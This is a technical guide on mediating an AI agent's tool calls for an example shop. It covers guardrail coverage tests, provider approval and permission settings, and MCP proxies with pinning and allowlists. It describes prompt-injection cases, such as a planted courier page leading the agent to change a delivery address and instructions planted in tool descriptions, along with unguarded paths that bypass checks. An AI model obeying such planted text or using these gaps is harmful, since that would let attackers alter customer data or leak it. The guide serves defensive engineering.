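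Third parties sometimes mislabel which tools the provider runs. Opper lists Anthropic's bash, computer, memory and text editor tools as run by the provider, but Anthropic's own table says that the developer's application runs all four. *Built-in Provider Tools*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, makes the same mistake with the memory tool. DigitalOcean lists function calling among its server-side tools, though it explains that the application runs the function. Where the sources conflict, the developer should go by the provider's page and then test.

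AG2 also ignores search settings that a provider doesn't support, without raising an error. A shop that limited searches to its couriers' websites would lose that limit if it switched from OpenAI to Gemini, even though the setting would still be in its code.

A Rust library on docs.rs represents Gemini's hosted file search as an ordinary local tool object with an `execute` function. The function only returns an error with the message that Gemini handles file search internally. A guard around this function would never check a search, even though it would look correct in a code review.

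### The refuse-everything test

The simplest check on an inventory is to install a guard that refuses every call and see what still runs. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the guard takes a few lines:

```python
@tool_input_guardrail
def refuse_everything(data):
    return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.reject_content(
        "Refused by the coverage test.")
```

The developer attaches it wherever the real guard would go, which in the SDK means every function tool. The rest of the setup should match the live agent, including the model, the SDK version, any gateway and the approval settings. Only the data should differ, so the shop, for example, would use a made-up customer, a payment service in test mode and an uploaded file that contains nothing private.

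The tester first runs each request without the guard, to confirm that it makes the model call the tool. With the guard in place, the tester asks for each tool again in a fresh conversation. Harmless requests for the shop could be:

- `lookup_order`: look up a test order.
- `issue_refund`: refund a small amount in test mode.
- `web_search`: search for tomorrow's weather in Leeds.
- `file_search`: find a nonsense phrase that appears only in the test file.
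- `code_interpreter`: add up a long column of numbers.
- `read_customer`: read the made-up customer's record.
- `update_customer`: change a note on that record.
- `shell`: create an empty file in a temporary folder.

The model's answer is poor evidence of what ran. A model can add up numbers without running code, and its answer can describe a search that never happened. The effects of the calls are better evidence, such as an entry in the database's log, a changed note or a new file. For built-in hosted tools, the tester has to rely on the provider's records. In Anthropic's responses, the tester should look for each call's result, since a call without one may still be pending. xAI provides a list of all attempted calls and a count of those that succeeded. The list is more useful here, because a call that fails may already have sent its arguments.

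The tester should record each attempt as refused, run, paused for approval or never made. If the shop's inventory is right, the guard will refuse `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, and the other six tools will run. Once the shop adds a refusal to its shell executor, only five will run. An approval request would also stop the two database calls, but the tester should record this separately because the provider's setting, not the guard, stopped them.

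After a refusal, the tester should let the model continue for a few steps and note whether it does the same job with a different tool.

### What the results prove

A single call that runs despite the guard proves there is a gap. A refusal is weaker evidence because the next call might take a path the guard misses.

Suppose that each attempt gets past the guard with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long run of refusals would be unlikely, so the tester can rule out any value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

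*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is an upper limit with 95% confidence:

| Attempts, all refused | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

An attempt counts towards *n* only if the model made the call. Even after 300 refusals in a row, up to about 10 in every 1,000 refunds could be unguarded.

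The formula also assumes that the attempts resemble the calls the agent will make later. Most gaps come from a path without a check, so sending the same request 300 times may test only one path. A better test varies the conditions by including calls with and without streaming, several calls in one response, calls after a handoff to another agent, and calls from code the model has written. The limit then applies to that mixture of calls, but not to an attacker who looks for a condition the tester left out.

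For local tools, the developer can also search the code for every place that starts a refund or runs a command. Any place without a check in front of it is a gap, even if no test reaches it.

### A recount in Governed MCP

Listing every path from an agent to the system is hard, even when the system is designed to check them all. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel, the privileged core that controls access to the machine, checks AI agents' tool calls. The paper's first version claimed that the system had 123 such paths and checked all of them. Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision after rebuilding the program that lists the paths. The rebuilt program found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43.

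| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Needs no check | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 unmediated paths only read descriptive information or touch nothing the rules protect, so Son argues they need no check. The other six reach protected resources. Judging by their names, they store and fetch data and exchange messages. Son left them for a later milestone and now claims complete mediation only for the first two rows of the table.

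The share of mediated paths, 73%, is about as uninformative as the shop's 32%. The six unguarded paths matter more, and Son names each of them, so readers can judge how serious the gap is. Even on a mediated path, the gateway can make the wrong decision. In Son's test of 101 tool calls, it blocked 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones.

The shop could miss paths in the same way if it thinks only about tools. `update_customer` is the obvious way to change an address, but a `shell` command could do it too if the machine holds the database password. For each thing worth protecting, the shop should list every tool that could reach it.

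### When to repeat the test

The shop should update the inventory and run the test again whenever it changes the tools, the model, the SDK, a gateway or an approval setting, and whenever an MCP server changes its list of tools.

Most of Anthropic's own tools have a date in their type, and Anthropic releases a new version when a tool's behaviour, schema or model support changes. Older versions remain available, so a developer who names one is less likely to be surprised by a change. But replacing `web_search_20250305` with `web_search_20260209` is enough to make search run inside code execution. The type of Anthropic's MCP connector has no date because its version is in a separate header.

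Switching to a new model can also force a developer to change tools. OpenAI has deprecated its built-in connectors to services such as Gmail and Dropbox for models released after 1 September 2026. Developers using those models must connect to an MCP server instead, and that server may offer different tools.

Some changes happen on the provider's side without any edit to the developer's program, so a short version of the test, with one harmless request for each tool, is worth running before every release and about once a month in between. The developer should save each set of results with the date, model name and software versions, to make it easy to spot a tool that used to be refused and now runs.

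## Restricting hosted tools with the provider's own settings

The shop's program can't stop a web search on OpenAI's servers, but it writes the request that makes the search possible. Each request lists the tools and their settings, which the provider applies where the calls run. The strongest settings remove an action completely, while weaker ones leave it available to the model and rely on a rule, a person or a classifier to screen each call.

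### Leaving the tool out

The provider can't run a tool that the model doesn't have. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes this for Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent loop for the developer. The server denies any call to a tool that the developer hasn't enabled, without checking any other rule.

The drawback of switching off a tool is that the agent loses the ability altogether. For the shop, `code_interpreter` is a good tool to switch off, because it accounted for only 60 of the 1,000 calls in the earlier sample and losing it may have little effect. The developer also has to switch off any unwanted tools that are on by default, such as web search in Managed Agents.

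Anyone who can edit an agent's program can restore a hosted tool that was removed from it. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, AWS allows web search only if the identity behind the request has permission to use it. An administrator can therefore withhold web search from an agent, whatever its developer writes in the request.

### Limiting which MCP tools the model gets

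An MCP server may offer dozens of tools when the agent needs only one or two. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting imports only the tools that the developer names. If the shop's agent only had to read customer records, the entry could look like this:

```json
{"type": "mcp", "server_label": "customer_db",
 "server_url": "https://db.shop.example/mcp",
 "authorization": "<access token>",
 "allowed_tools": ["read_customer"]}
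```

The agent could no longer call `update_customer` or any tool the server adds later. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* recommends the setting mainly because long tool lists are slow and expensive, but it also suggests leaving out tools that can write data or that have financial or security implications.

The `allowed_tools` setting matches only tool names. `read_customer` can still read any customer's record, and whoever runs the server can change what the tool does without changing its name. The shop can add a second layer of protection by using an access token that only permits reading. The database will then reject writes even if someone later deletes the `allowed_tools` line.

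### Limiting sites, live access and the number of searches

The shop wants `web_search` for couriers' notices, so it could restrict the tool to couriers' websites. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones:

```json
{"type": "web_search",
 "filters": {"allowed_domains": ["courier-a.example",
                                 "courier-b.example"]}}
```

An allowlist of domains is much safer than a blocklist, because an attacker can plant text on a site that the blocklist doesn't include. But even a short allowlist only limits where results come from. It doesn't inspect queries, so the model could still include a customer's phone number in one. Approved sites can also contain untrustworthy text. For example, if a courier's site publishes customer reviews, anyone can add text there.

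The blocklist may also be less reliable. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a user reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, or about 6%. The post shows no confirmation from OpenAI, and the user's setup could be the cause. A developer can test the blocklist by blocking a site, asking for something only that site would have, and reading the list of sources in the response.

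Anthropic's filters follow different rules, so a developer can't reuse an OpenAI list unchanged. Anthropic rejects a request that has both an allowlist and a blocklist, whereas OpenAI's example uses both. Anthropic's web search accepts an entry with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, but web fetch compares only domains and never matches such an entry. As a result, the entry blocks pages the developer wanted if it is in a web fetch allowlist, and blocks nothing if it is in a blocklist, which the developer may not notice.

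OpenAI also lets a developer turn off live access to the web. With `external_web_access` set to `false`, the search tool uses only content that OpenAI has already cached or indexed. This should prevent the agent from sending data to an outside site by requesting a page from it. The cached pages can still contain planted text, and they may be too old for delivery notices. The older `web_search_preview` tool ignores the setting and uses the live web. On Bedrock, AWS has a separate permission for live access, so an administrator can again make the decision.

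Anthropic's `max_uses` setting caps how many times Claude can use a tool. A limit of five searches stops a runaway loop and reduces the number of unfamiliar pages the model reads. It does little to prevent leaks, because a single search is enough to cause one.

### Requiring approval, message by message

The settings described so far apply the same limits to every call. An approval request instead makes an individual call wait for the developer's program, which can inspect the arguments. OpenAI offers approval requests for MCP calls but not for web search, file search or code interpreter.

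Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to change a delivery address. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The shop's program sends the customer's message, along with an MCP entry that has `require_approval` set to `"always"`.
2. The API gets the list of tools from the database server, and the model generates a call to `update_customer`. Instead of sending the call to the server, the API returns a response containing an `mcp_approval_request`.
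3. The program accepts or refuses the call by sending a new request with an `mcp_approval_response`.
4. If the program accepted, the API sends the call to the server and puts the output into the model's context. The model then continues, and the next response includes an `mcp_call` record.

The approval request in step 2 might look like this:

```json
{"type": "mcp_approval_request", "id": "mcpr_01",
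 "server_label": "customer_db", "name": "update_customer",
 "arguments": "{\"customer_id\": \"C-881\",
                \"address\": \"4 Mill Lane, Leeds\"}"}
```

The `arguments` field is a string that itself contains JSON, so the program has to parse it before comparing any values. To accept the call, the program adds this to the input of its next request:

```json
{"type": "mcp_approval_response",
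 "approval_request_id": "mcpr_01", "approve": true}
```

The new request also has to identify the earlier response or include its contents, and it must repeat the access token.

OpenAI says that by default it asks for approval before sharing any data with an MCP server. But the API fetches the server's list of tools before the first approval request, so approval can't protect the model from text planted in the tool descriptions, which are already in its context by then.

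A developer who trusts some of a server's tools can exempt them from approval by name. The others still require approval, including any that the server adds later.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript, the equivalent option, `requireApproval`, has a different default, `'never'`, according to the April 2026 version of OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A shop that relied on the API's default would therefore lose its approval requests if it used the SDK. Setting the option explicitly in both is safest.

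### A rule for the customer database

A person doesn't have to answer approval requests. The JavaScript SDK has an `onApproval` callback, a function in the developer's program that receives each request and returns a decision. The shop could use it to allow database calls only for the customer who is signed in:

```javascript
const sameCustomer = async (context, item) => {
  const known = ["read_customer", "update_customer"];
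  const args = JSON.parse(item.arguments);
  const approve = known.includes(item.name)
    && args.customer_id === context.context.customerId;
  return approve
    ? { approve }
    : { approve, reason: "Not the signed-in customer." };
};

const customerDb = hostedMcpTool({
  serverLabel: "customer_db",
  serverUrl: "https://db.shop.example/mcp",
  authorization: token,
  requireApproval: "always",
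  onApproval: sameCustomer,
});
```

The customer number in `context` has to come from the shop's login system. If the program took it from the conversation, planted text could change both sides of the comparison.

When customer C-881 is signed in, the rule approves an update to C-881's record and refuses one to C-512's. It also refuses any tool it doesn't recognise. The callback runs only when the approval setting requires it, so a developer who supplies the rule but leaves out `requireApproval` gets no check. The refuse-everything test would catch this mistake if the tester also made the callback refuse every request.

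The rule might not have stopped the earlier attack, in which a page about late parcels led the agent to change a delivery address. If the planted text led the agent to change the address of the customer who had asked the question, the customer number would match and the call would pass. The shop could prevent this by holding every change of address until the customer confirms it on the shop's website, outside the conversation with the model. The wait may be long, so the program should handle the change as a request for human approval. The SDK then interrupts the run and lets the program continue it after someone has decided.

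### What approval adds to the shop's coverage

An approval request lets the program check a call's arguments but not its result. After the program accepts a `read_customer` call, OpenAI puts the server's reply straight into the model's context. The reply might contain card details that the model doesn't need, or text that someone planted in the notes field. The shop's program can read the reply in the `mcp_call` record, but only after the model has processed it. To check the reply first, the shop would have to put an MCP proxy in front of the server or run the connection itself.

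With approval on for both database tools and a check in the shell executor, the shop's coverage looks like this:

| Tools | What makes the call wait | Pre-call check | Result check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` | The SDK's tool guardrails | Yes | Yes |
| `shell` | The check in the shop's executor | Yes | Yes |
| `read_customer`, `update_customer` | OpenAI's approval requests | Yes | No |
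| `web_search`, `file_search`, `code_interpreter` | Nothing | No | No |
| **Tools covered** | | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** |

The two extra pre-call checks are valuable because `update_customer` ranked second for harm. The three most harmful tools now each have a check that can refuse a call.

Approval also lets the shop separate private data from web search. The program sends the list of tools again when it answers an approval request, so it could leave out `web_search` when it approves a `read_customer` call and in every later request in that conversation. The customer's record would then never be in the model's context while a search was possible. The shop should test that the API accepts the shorter list, since Anthropic's API returns an error if a program drops a tool that has a call pending.

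### The cost of asking

Every approval adds a round trip, which brings back part of the delay that provider-run MCP connections are meant to avoid. OpenAI's guide promotes these connections as faster than function tools, whose calls have to travel from the model to the developer's program, then to the outside service and back. In the shop's sample of 1,000 calls, 85 go to the customer database, so requiring approval for each could add 85 requests.

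A rule in code can answer each approval request almost instantly, but the shop still has much of the overhead of a function tool and can't check the result. If every call to a server needs approval, it may be better to run the connection in the shop's program.

People are slower, and if a member of staff took 20 seconds over each request, 85 requests would take about 28 minutes. The larger problem is that nearly all the requests would be harmless, and someone who has accepted 80 of them in a row is likely to accept the next one without reading it, even though a single malicious request is enough for an attacker.

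The shop can reduce this risk by asking people to approve fewer calls. The rule in code can accept reads for the signed-in customer and refuse calls for anyone else. A person would then review only the 15 updates, which would take about 5 minutes in total. The approval screen should also show the old address and what the customer asked for, because a reviewer who sees only the raw arguments can't tell whether `4 Mill Lane, Leeds` is the right address.

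### Permission policies in Claude Managed Agents

Claude's ordinary API has no approval requests for hosted tools, but Managed Agents has three permission policies. A developer can apply a policy to a set of tools or a single tool.

| Policy | What happens to a call | Default for |
|---|---|---|
| `always_allow` | It runs without confirmation | Anthropic's prebuilt agent tools |
| `always_ask` | The session pauses until the developer allows or denies it | MCP tools |
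| `auto` | Anthropic's server evaluates it, then runs it, denies it or pauses for approval | None |

MCP tools require approval by default. Anthropic says this prevents a tool newly added to a server from running unapproved. The prebuilt tools, which Anthropic controls, run without approval unless the developer changes the policy.

This default matters because the prebuilt set includes bash. In the ordinary API, bash is a provider-defined local tool, so the developer's program can refuse a command. In Managed Agents, bash runs on the server and is subject to permission policies. A developer who moves an agent to the service and keeps the defaults loses the chance to refuse a command, though setting bash to `always_ask` restores a pause before each one.

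Unlike OpenAI's approval requests, the policies cover built-in tools as well as MCP tools, so `always_ask` on the whole prebuilt set should make web searches wait for confirmation too. As with OpenAI, the developer sees the arguments before the call, but the confirmation step doesn't let them inspect the result before the model reads it.

When a call needs confirmation, the session sends an event describing the call and normally waits indefinitely for an answer. The developer's program answers with `allow` or `deny`. It can attach a message explaining a denial, and the agent receives that message as the result of the call.

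Running sessions keep the tool settings they started with. If the shop discovers an attack and changes `update_customer` to `always_ask`, the change protects only new sessions, so the shop also has to deal with the ones already open.

### Letting Anthropic's server decide

Under `auto`, the server evaluates each call based on the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It runs calls it classifies as safe, denies those it classifies as high-risk, and refers those it can't classify to the developer. The developer's program can't override a denial.

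The server takes the user's intent only from messages that the developer's program sends as user messages. It ignores apparent instructions in web pages, tool results and MCP replies. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, since text planted on a web page can't count as the user's permission.

It is a weaker defence for a customer-support agent. The shop would send every customer's words as user messages, so a customer could get a call allowed by lying about their intent. Anthropic warns about this and recommends `always_ask` for any tool that the end user shouldn't be able to run without review. The server treats some calls as high-risk no matter who asks for them, but the documentation doesn't list those calls.

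### Microsoft Foundry's intervention points

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, can check both the calls and the results of some hosted tools. A Foundry guardrail is a set of controls, and each control specifies a risk, an action and one or more points at which to look for the risk. Microsoft calls these intervention points:

- *User input* is the message sent to the agent.
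- *Tool call* is the action that the agent proposes and the data it would send.
- *Tool response* is what the tool returns.
- *Output* is the final answer to the user.

The tool-call point works as a pre-call check. If a control finds prohibited content in a proposed call, Foundry doesn't run the call, and the agent stops until the user sends another message. The tool-response point works as a result check that can scan everything a tool returns for prompt injection and stop the agent before the injected text enters its memory. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic settings described so far gives the developer a result check on a hosted tool.

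Both tool points are in preview, and their controls affect only tools that support them. In April 2026, Microsoft listed eight such tools: Bing Grounding, Bing Custom Search, Azure AI Search, Browser Automation, SharePoint Grounding, Azure Functions, Fabric Data Agent and the OpenAPI tool, which connects an agent to outside web services.

Microsoft also offers web search, code interpreter, file search and MCP servers in Foundry, but none of these was on the list. A shop that built its agent with them could switch on both of a guardrail's tool points and still have no check on its customer database. It might get more coverage from supported tools, such as Bing Grounding for its searches and Azure AI Search for its manuals.

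If a developer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail replaces the one on the underlying model, so the developer can't assume that the stricter of the two applies. Microsoft says the "Low" severity level flags content of low severity and above, which would catch the most, but it also labels this level the least restrictive. Because of this contradiction, a developer should test the chosen level with mild and severe examples before relying on it.

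Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. Checking both the call and the response would therefore add about 100 to 200 milliseconds to each tool call, far less time than a person would take to check them.

### How far to rely on the provider's judgement

The best argument for using these classifiers is that they run on the provider's side, as the hosted call does, so they can stop the call before it does any harm without involving the developer's program. A provider can also check a tool's result before the model reads it, as Foundry does. For a hosted web search, the developer may have no other way to get such a check.

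Their rules are coarse, though. Foundry's controls check for general risks such as hate, violence, personal information and prompt injection. The shop needs to check whether a customer number matches the current session, which none of Foundry's listed controls does. A false delivery address looks just like a real one and contains nothing hateful or violent.

The developer can't inspect the rules either. When `auto` denies a call, Anthropic gives the reason as `high_risk`, which doesn't explain what was wrong with the call. Anthropic's description of the policy includes no error rates, and these can vary widely. In Ray's tests, one judge model blocked most calls and another missed most attacks. A developer can measure a classifier's error rates with test calls, but the provider may change the classifier afterwards, even if the developer's program stays the same.

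The shop should therefore enforce its own rules wherever it can pause a call to check them, and use the provider's classifier as an additional check. `auto` is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are easy to undo. For `update_customer`, a short rule that the shop can read and test is better than a sophisticated one that it can't. For web search on a platform without approval requests, a classifier is better than nothing, but the shop should still limit which sites can be searched and keep private data out of the conversation where it can.

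### Records of hosted calls

Records can show what happened and whether the settings worked, although they can't stop a call. OpenAI's `mcp_call` item contains the tool's name, arguments, output and any error. It also has an `approval_request_id` field, which is empty in OpenAI's examples of calls that skipped approval. The shop could search its logs for `update_customer` calls with an empty field, which would suggest that someone had turned approval off.

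Web searches leave a less complete record. OpenAI's `web_search_call` item shows whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for text within one. OpenAI says the item usually, but not always, includes the search queries. A log with no phone numbers is therefore weak evidence that none left the conversation. The item can also list every URL the model consulted, but only if the developer asks for the sources in the request.

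In Managed Agents, each event for a hosted call records whether the permission check allowed the call, denied it or asked for approval. Most events also name the policy that applied, so the shop can tell calls a person approved from calls that ran automatically.

The provider may not keep these records for long. OpenAI keeps logs of data sent to MCP servers for 30 days if the developer sets the API to store responses. It doesn't keep them for organisations with *zero data retention* (ZDR), which means the provider doesn't store the content of requests and responses after processing them. Under ZDR, the program also has to resend earlier items when it answers an approval request, because there is no stored response to refer to.

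The basic versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools are eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Versions from February 2026 onwards are not eligible by default because they use code execution to filter results, but a developer can make them eligible by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`. Managed Agents isn't eligible unless the developer hosts it, and its transcripts remain until the developer deletes them.

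Zero Data Retention (ZDR) covers only the provider. An MCP server follows its own retention policy, so the company that runs it may keep a customer's address long after OpenAI has discarded it. Promises about where data stays also cover only the provider. OpenAI can keep its own processing in Europe, but the developer is responsible for making sure the MCP server does too.

OpenAI recommends that developers keep their own log of the data they share with MCP servers and review it periodically. Under ZDR, this may be the only record the shop has. Each entry should include the call, time, model, tool settings, approval decision and customer session. OpenAI discards most of the server's address after each request, so the shop should record the full address too. The log will contain customers' personal data, so the shop has to restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

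## Putting a proxy in front of MCP servers

OpenAI's approval requests let the shop check a database call before it runs, but not the record the call returns. An MCP proxy can check both. The proxy looks like an ordinary MCP server to the caller and an ordinary client to the real server. Each call crosses the network as a `tools/call` message, which the proxy can read and refuse to pass on, whether OpenAI or the shop's own program runs the connection.

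A proxy matters even more with providers that offer less control. Anthropic's MCP connector and xAI's remote MCP tools have no approval requests, so a shop that used them might have no other way to stop an individual database call. A shop that changes providers can also keep its rules and only has to give the new provider the proxy's address.

### What the proxy does with each message

When the caller sends `tools/list`, the proxy fetches the server's list and removes every tool that isn't on the shop's allowlist. This can remove many tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) counts over 90 on GitHub's official server, including one that deletes files.

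The proxy should also *pin* each remaining definition, which means comparing it with a version that someone at the shop has reviewed. A hash, a short fingerprint of the text, is enough for the comparison:

```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

If the fingerprint changes, the proxy withholds the tool until someone reviews the new version. The fingerprint should cover the description as well as the schema, because the model reads both. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an experimental proxy called ARM that hashes only the input schema, so its pinning rule would miss a change to the description.

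Pinning a tool's definition does not prevent changes to the code that runs when the tool is called. In September 2025, an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark began sending copies of its users' emails to an attacker after an update. Errico and colleagues recommend running only reviewed versions of a server and repeating the review before every update. The shop can do this for a server it hosts, but not for one that another company runs.

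A model can sometimes still call a tool after it has been removed from the list. OpenAI's API reuses the list it already has in a conversation, and OpenAI's JavaScript SDK can cache lists. The proxy must therefore apply the allowlist again when a `tools/call` message arrives.

The proxy then checks the arguments. The shop allows database calls only for the signed-in customer, but the proxy has no access to the login session, so it needs the customer number from a source that the model doesn't control. If OpenAI runs the connection, the shop's program can put a short-lived token for that customer in the `authorization` field. If the program runs the connection, the SDK's `toolMetaResolver` option can attach the number to each call as metadata.

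Suppose customer C-881 is signed in and asks to change a phone number. Leaving out some metadata, the proxy receives this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <token issued for C-881>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_customer
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_customer",
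            "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-881",
                          "phone": "0113 496 0142"}}}
```

The customer number matches the token, so the proxy forwards the call and returns the server's reply:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Phone number updated."}]}}
```

If the next call has the same token but names customer C-512, the proxy answers it without contacting the server:

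```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
 "result": {"isError": true,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "This update is not available."}]}}
```

The message is vague on purpose because, as Chinaei points out, a refusal can itself leak information. "You may not edit C-512" would confirm that C-512 exists, and the agent might repeat that in a later call. The proxy should give the same answer whether the record belongs to someone else or doesn't exist.

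Changes of address still need the customer's confirmation on the shop's website. The proxy shouldn't hold the call while it waits for the confirmation, since the caller may time out. It can reject the call with a message asking the customer to confirm the change, then accept the call when it is repeated after the website has recorded the confirmation.

Results go through the proxy on their way back. For `read_customer`, the safest check is to keep only permitted fields, such as name and delivery address. This removes card details without the proxy having to recognise a card number. It also removes the free-text notes, where someone could have planted instructions. If the server streams its result, the proxy has to collect all the pieces before it can check the whole result.

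The proxy's log should include the customer, the call, the decision and the rule behind it. It will also contain refused calls, which the database server never receives. ARM stores a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could also recalculate the hashes, so the shop should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else.

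### What the July 2026 version of MCP changes

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 makes some of this work easier. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* explains the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers in the example above. These headers repeat values from the message body, so a proxy can route, count and log calls without reading the body. The server must reject a request whose headers and body don't match.

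A guard still has to read the body, because the arguments are there. The guard itself should also reject requests whose headers and body don't match, since an older server behind it may ignore the new headers and act on the body.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists also no longer vary by connection. A shop that wants to hide `update_customer` from some callers has to do so based on their permissions, not on what they did earlier in the connection. Without sessions, the running total for a rule such as "no more than three updates per customer per day" needs another key, such as the customer number in the token.

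A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the shop's database server used handles, the proxy would have to check that each one belonged to the signed-in customer, because a valid handle might give access to another customer's data.

In exchange, the shop can more easily run several copies of the proxy. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, any copy of a server can handle any request under the new version. The copies still need a shared store for running totals. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) also mentions trace-context keys, which operators can use to link log entries from different programs for the same request.

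For now, a proxy may have to support both the old and new formats. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still rolling out across Claude products.

### Where to put the proxy

The same rules work in several places, but each arrangement exposes different things and has its own defaults.

| Placement | What is exposed | Who authenticates to whom | Default to check |
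|---|---|---|---|
| Between the shop's program and the server | Nothing outside the shop's network | The program to the proxy, and the proxy to the server | OpenAI's JavaScript SDK lists no approval setting |
| At a public address | The proxy | OpenAI to the proxy with the shop's token, and the proxy to the server | Approval is on in OpenAI's API but off in its JavaScript SDK |
| Behind OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel | No public address, but OpenAI relays the messages | The tunnel client to OpenAI and, if configured, to the proxy; the proxy to the server | The same as for a public address |
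| Called from an agent's session environment | The proxy, to code in that environment | The environment to the proxy, and the proxy to the server | OpenAI makes the connection unless `connection_origin` says otherwise |

Putting the proxy between the shop's program and the server is the simplest arrangement, because everything can stay on a private network. It requires an application-run connection, so the shop has to stop giving OpenAI the server's address. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's SDK documentation lists no approval setting for such connections. A developer who switches the database from a provider-run connection therefore loses the API's default approval requests and has to replace them with a check in the program or the proxy. The program could do all the checking itself, but a proxy lets several agents share one set of rules and keeps the database credential out of each agent's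 program.

If the proxy has a public address, the shop gives OpenAI that address in `server_url`, and OpenAI calls it over the internet. The database server can stay private behind the proxy, but anyone may find the proxy and try to use it, even if the shop doesn't advertise the address. Padilla's survey found servers through eleven sources, including public records of web certificates.

The survey confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. It found 68 flaws serious enough to report, including some that gave access to databases or internal networks. Of the servers tested, 91.8% had no OAuth, the usual system of access tokens. Those servers were not necessarily all insecure, since some may use another kind of login or be open on purpose, as OpenAI's own documentation server is. The survey is also the work of one independent researcher, but it still gives the shop good reason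 to require a token for every message. This includes `tools/list`, since an open list would show strangers what the agent can do.

**Behind Secure MCP Tunnel.** OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a way to avoid the public address, so that no one outside has to connect to the shop's network. The shop runs `tunnel-client` inside its network. The client opens an outbound connection to OpenAI, collects any waiting MCP requests, forwards them to a local address and sends the replies back the same way.

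The shop still needs the proxy to apply its rules, because the tunnel only provides a route. The local address in the client's settings must therefore be the proxy's, not the database server's. In one layout OpenAI suggests, the client runs beside the MCP server. A shop that copied this layout unchanged would bypass its own proxy.

The client authenticates to OpenAI with an API key and, optionally, a certificate. It can also present a certificate to the proxy, which lets the proxy reject other callers. OpenAI controls access to the tunnel through permissions within the organisation, so a colleague with the right permission could connect another agent to it. The proxy should still require the customer's token, and the shop should test that the token arrives through the tunnel.

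Some of the tunnel's other features can leave gaps:

- OpenAI's audit log records changes to the tunnel's settings, and the client doesn't log raw HTTP traffic by default. The shop needs the proxy's log to know what passed through.
- A feature called Harpoon lets OpenAI's products call other private web services that the shop has listed. These calls don't pass through the MCP proxy.
- If the client loses its connection, requests fail until it reconnects. This is safe, but the agent can't use the database in the meantime.

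Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, gives OpenAI's reasons for the design. A virtual private network (VPN) often connects more of two networks than one tool needs, and a tunnel from another company adds a supplier that the shop has to trust. OpenAI will process the calls and results in any case, so relaying them through its tunnel exposes little that it wouldn't already receive. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but anyone can inspect the part that runs in the shop's network, because OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) is open source. The client was at version 0.0.10 in July 2026, so it is probably still changing.

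**From a session environment.** OpenAI's Agents API runs the agent loop but can make MCP connections from the session's environment, the machine or container in which the agent's commands run. The shop could point that environment at its proxy:

```json
{"type": "mcp", "server_label": "customer_db",
 "transport": {"type": "http",
   "server_url": "https://mcp-proxy.shop.internal/mcp",
   "authorization": "Bearer <token issued for C-881>"},
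 "connection_origin": "environment",
 "allowed_tools": ["read_customer", "update_customer"],
 "required": true}
```

If `required` is `true`, the turn fails when the agent can't reach the proxy. OpenAI's page on these connections describes tool allowlists but no approval requests, so the shop shouldn't assume that any call will pause for approval.

The main risk is that code written by the agent can read credentials kept in the same environment. OpenAI recommends using a trusted proxy to supply them from outside. The code may still be able to read the customer's token, but anyone who uses it must follow the proxy's rules.

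The shop can't always rely on network restrictions to keep that code away from the database. If OpenAI hosts the environment and the MCP server runs there as a local process, the developer can't choose the disabled or restricted network settings. The database server then has to reject direct connections itself.

### Making the proxy the only path

Whether a proxy gives complete mediation depends on how the shop deploys it. Chinaei says of ARM that code alone can't guarantee this. The shop can do most of the work in four steps:

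1. Create a new database credential and give it only to the proxy.
2. Revoke every credential that agents, scripts or providers used before.
3. Configure the database server to accept connections only from the proxy.
4. Try to reach the server directly from the agent's machine, with both an old credential and the customer's token. Every attempt should fail.

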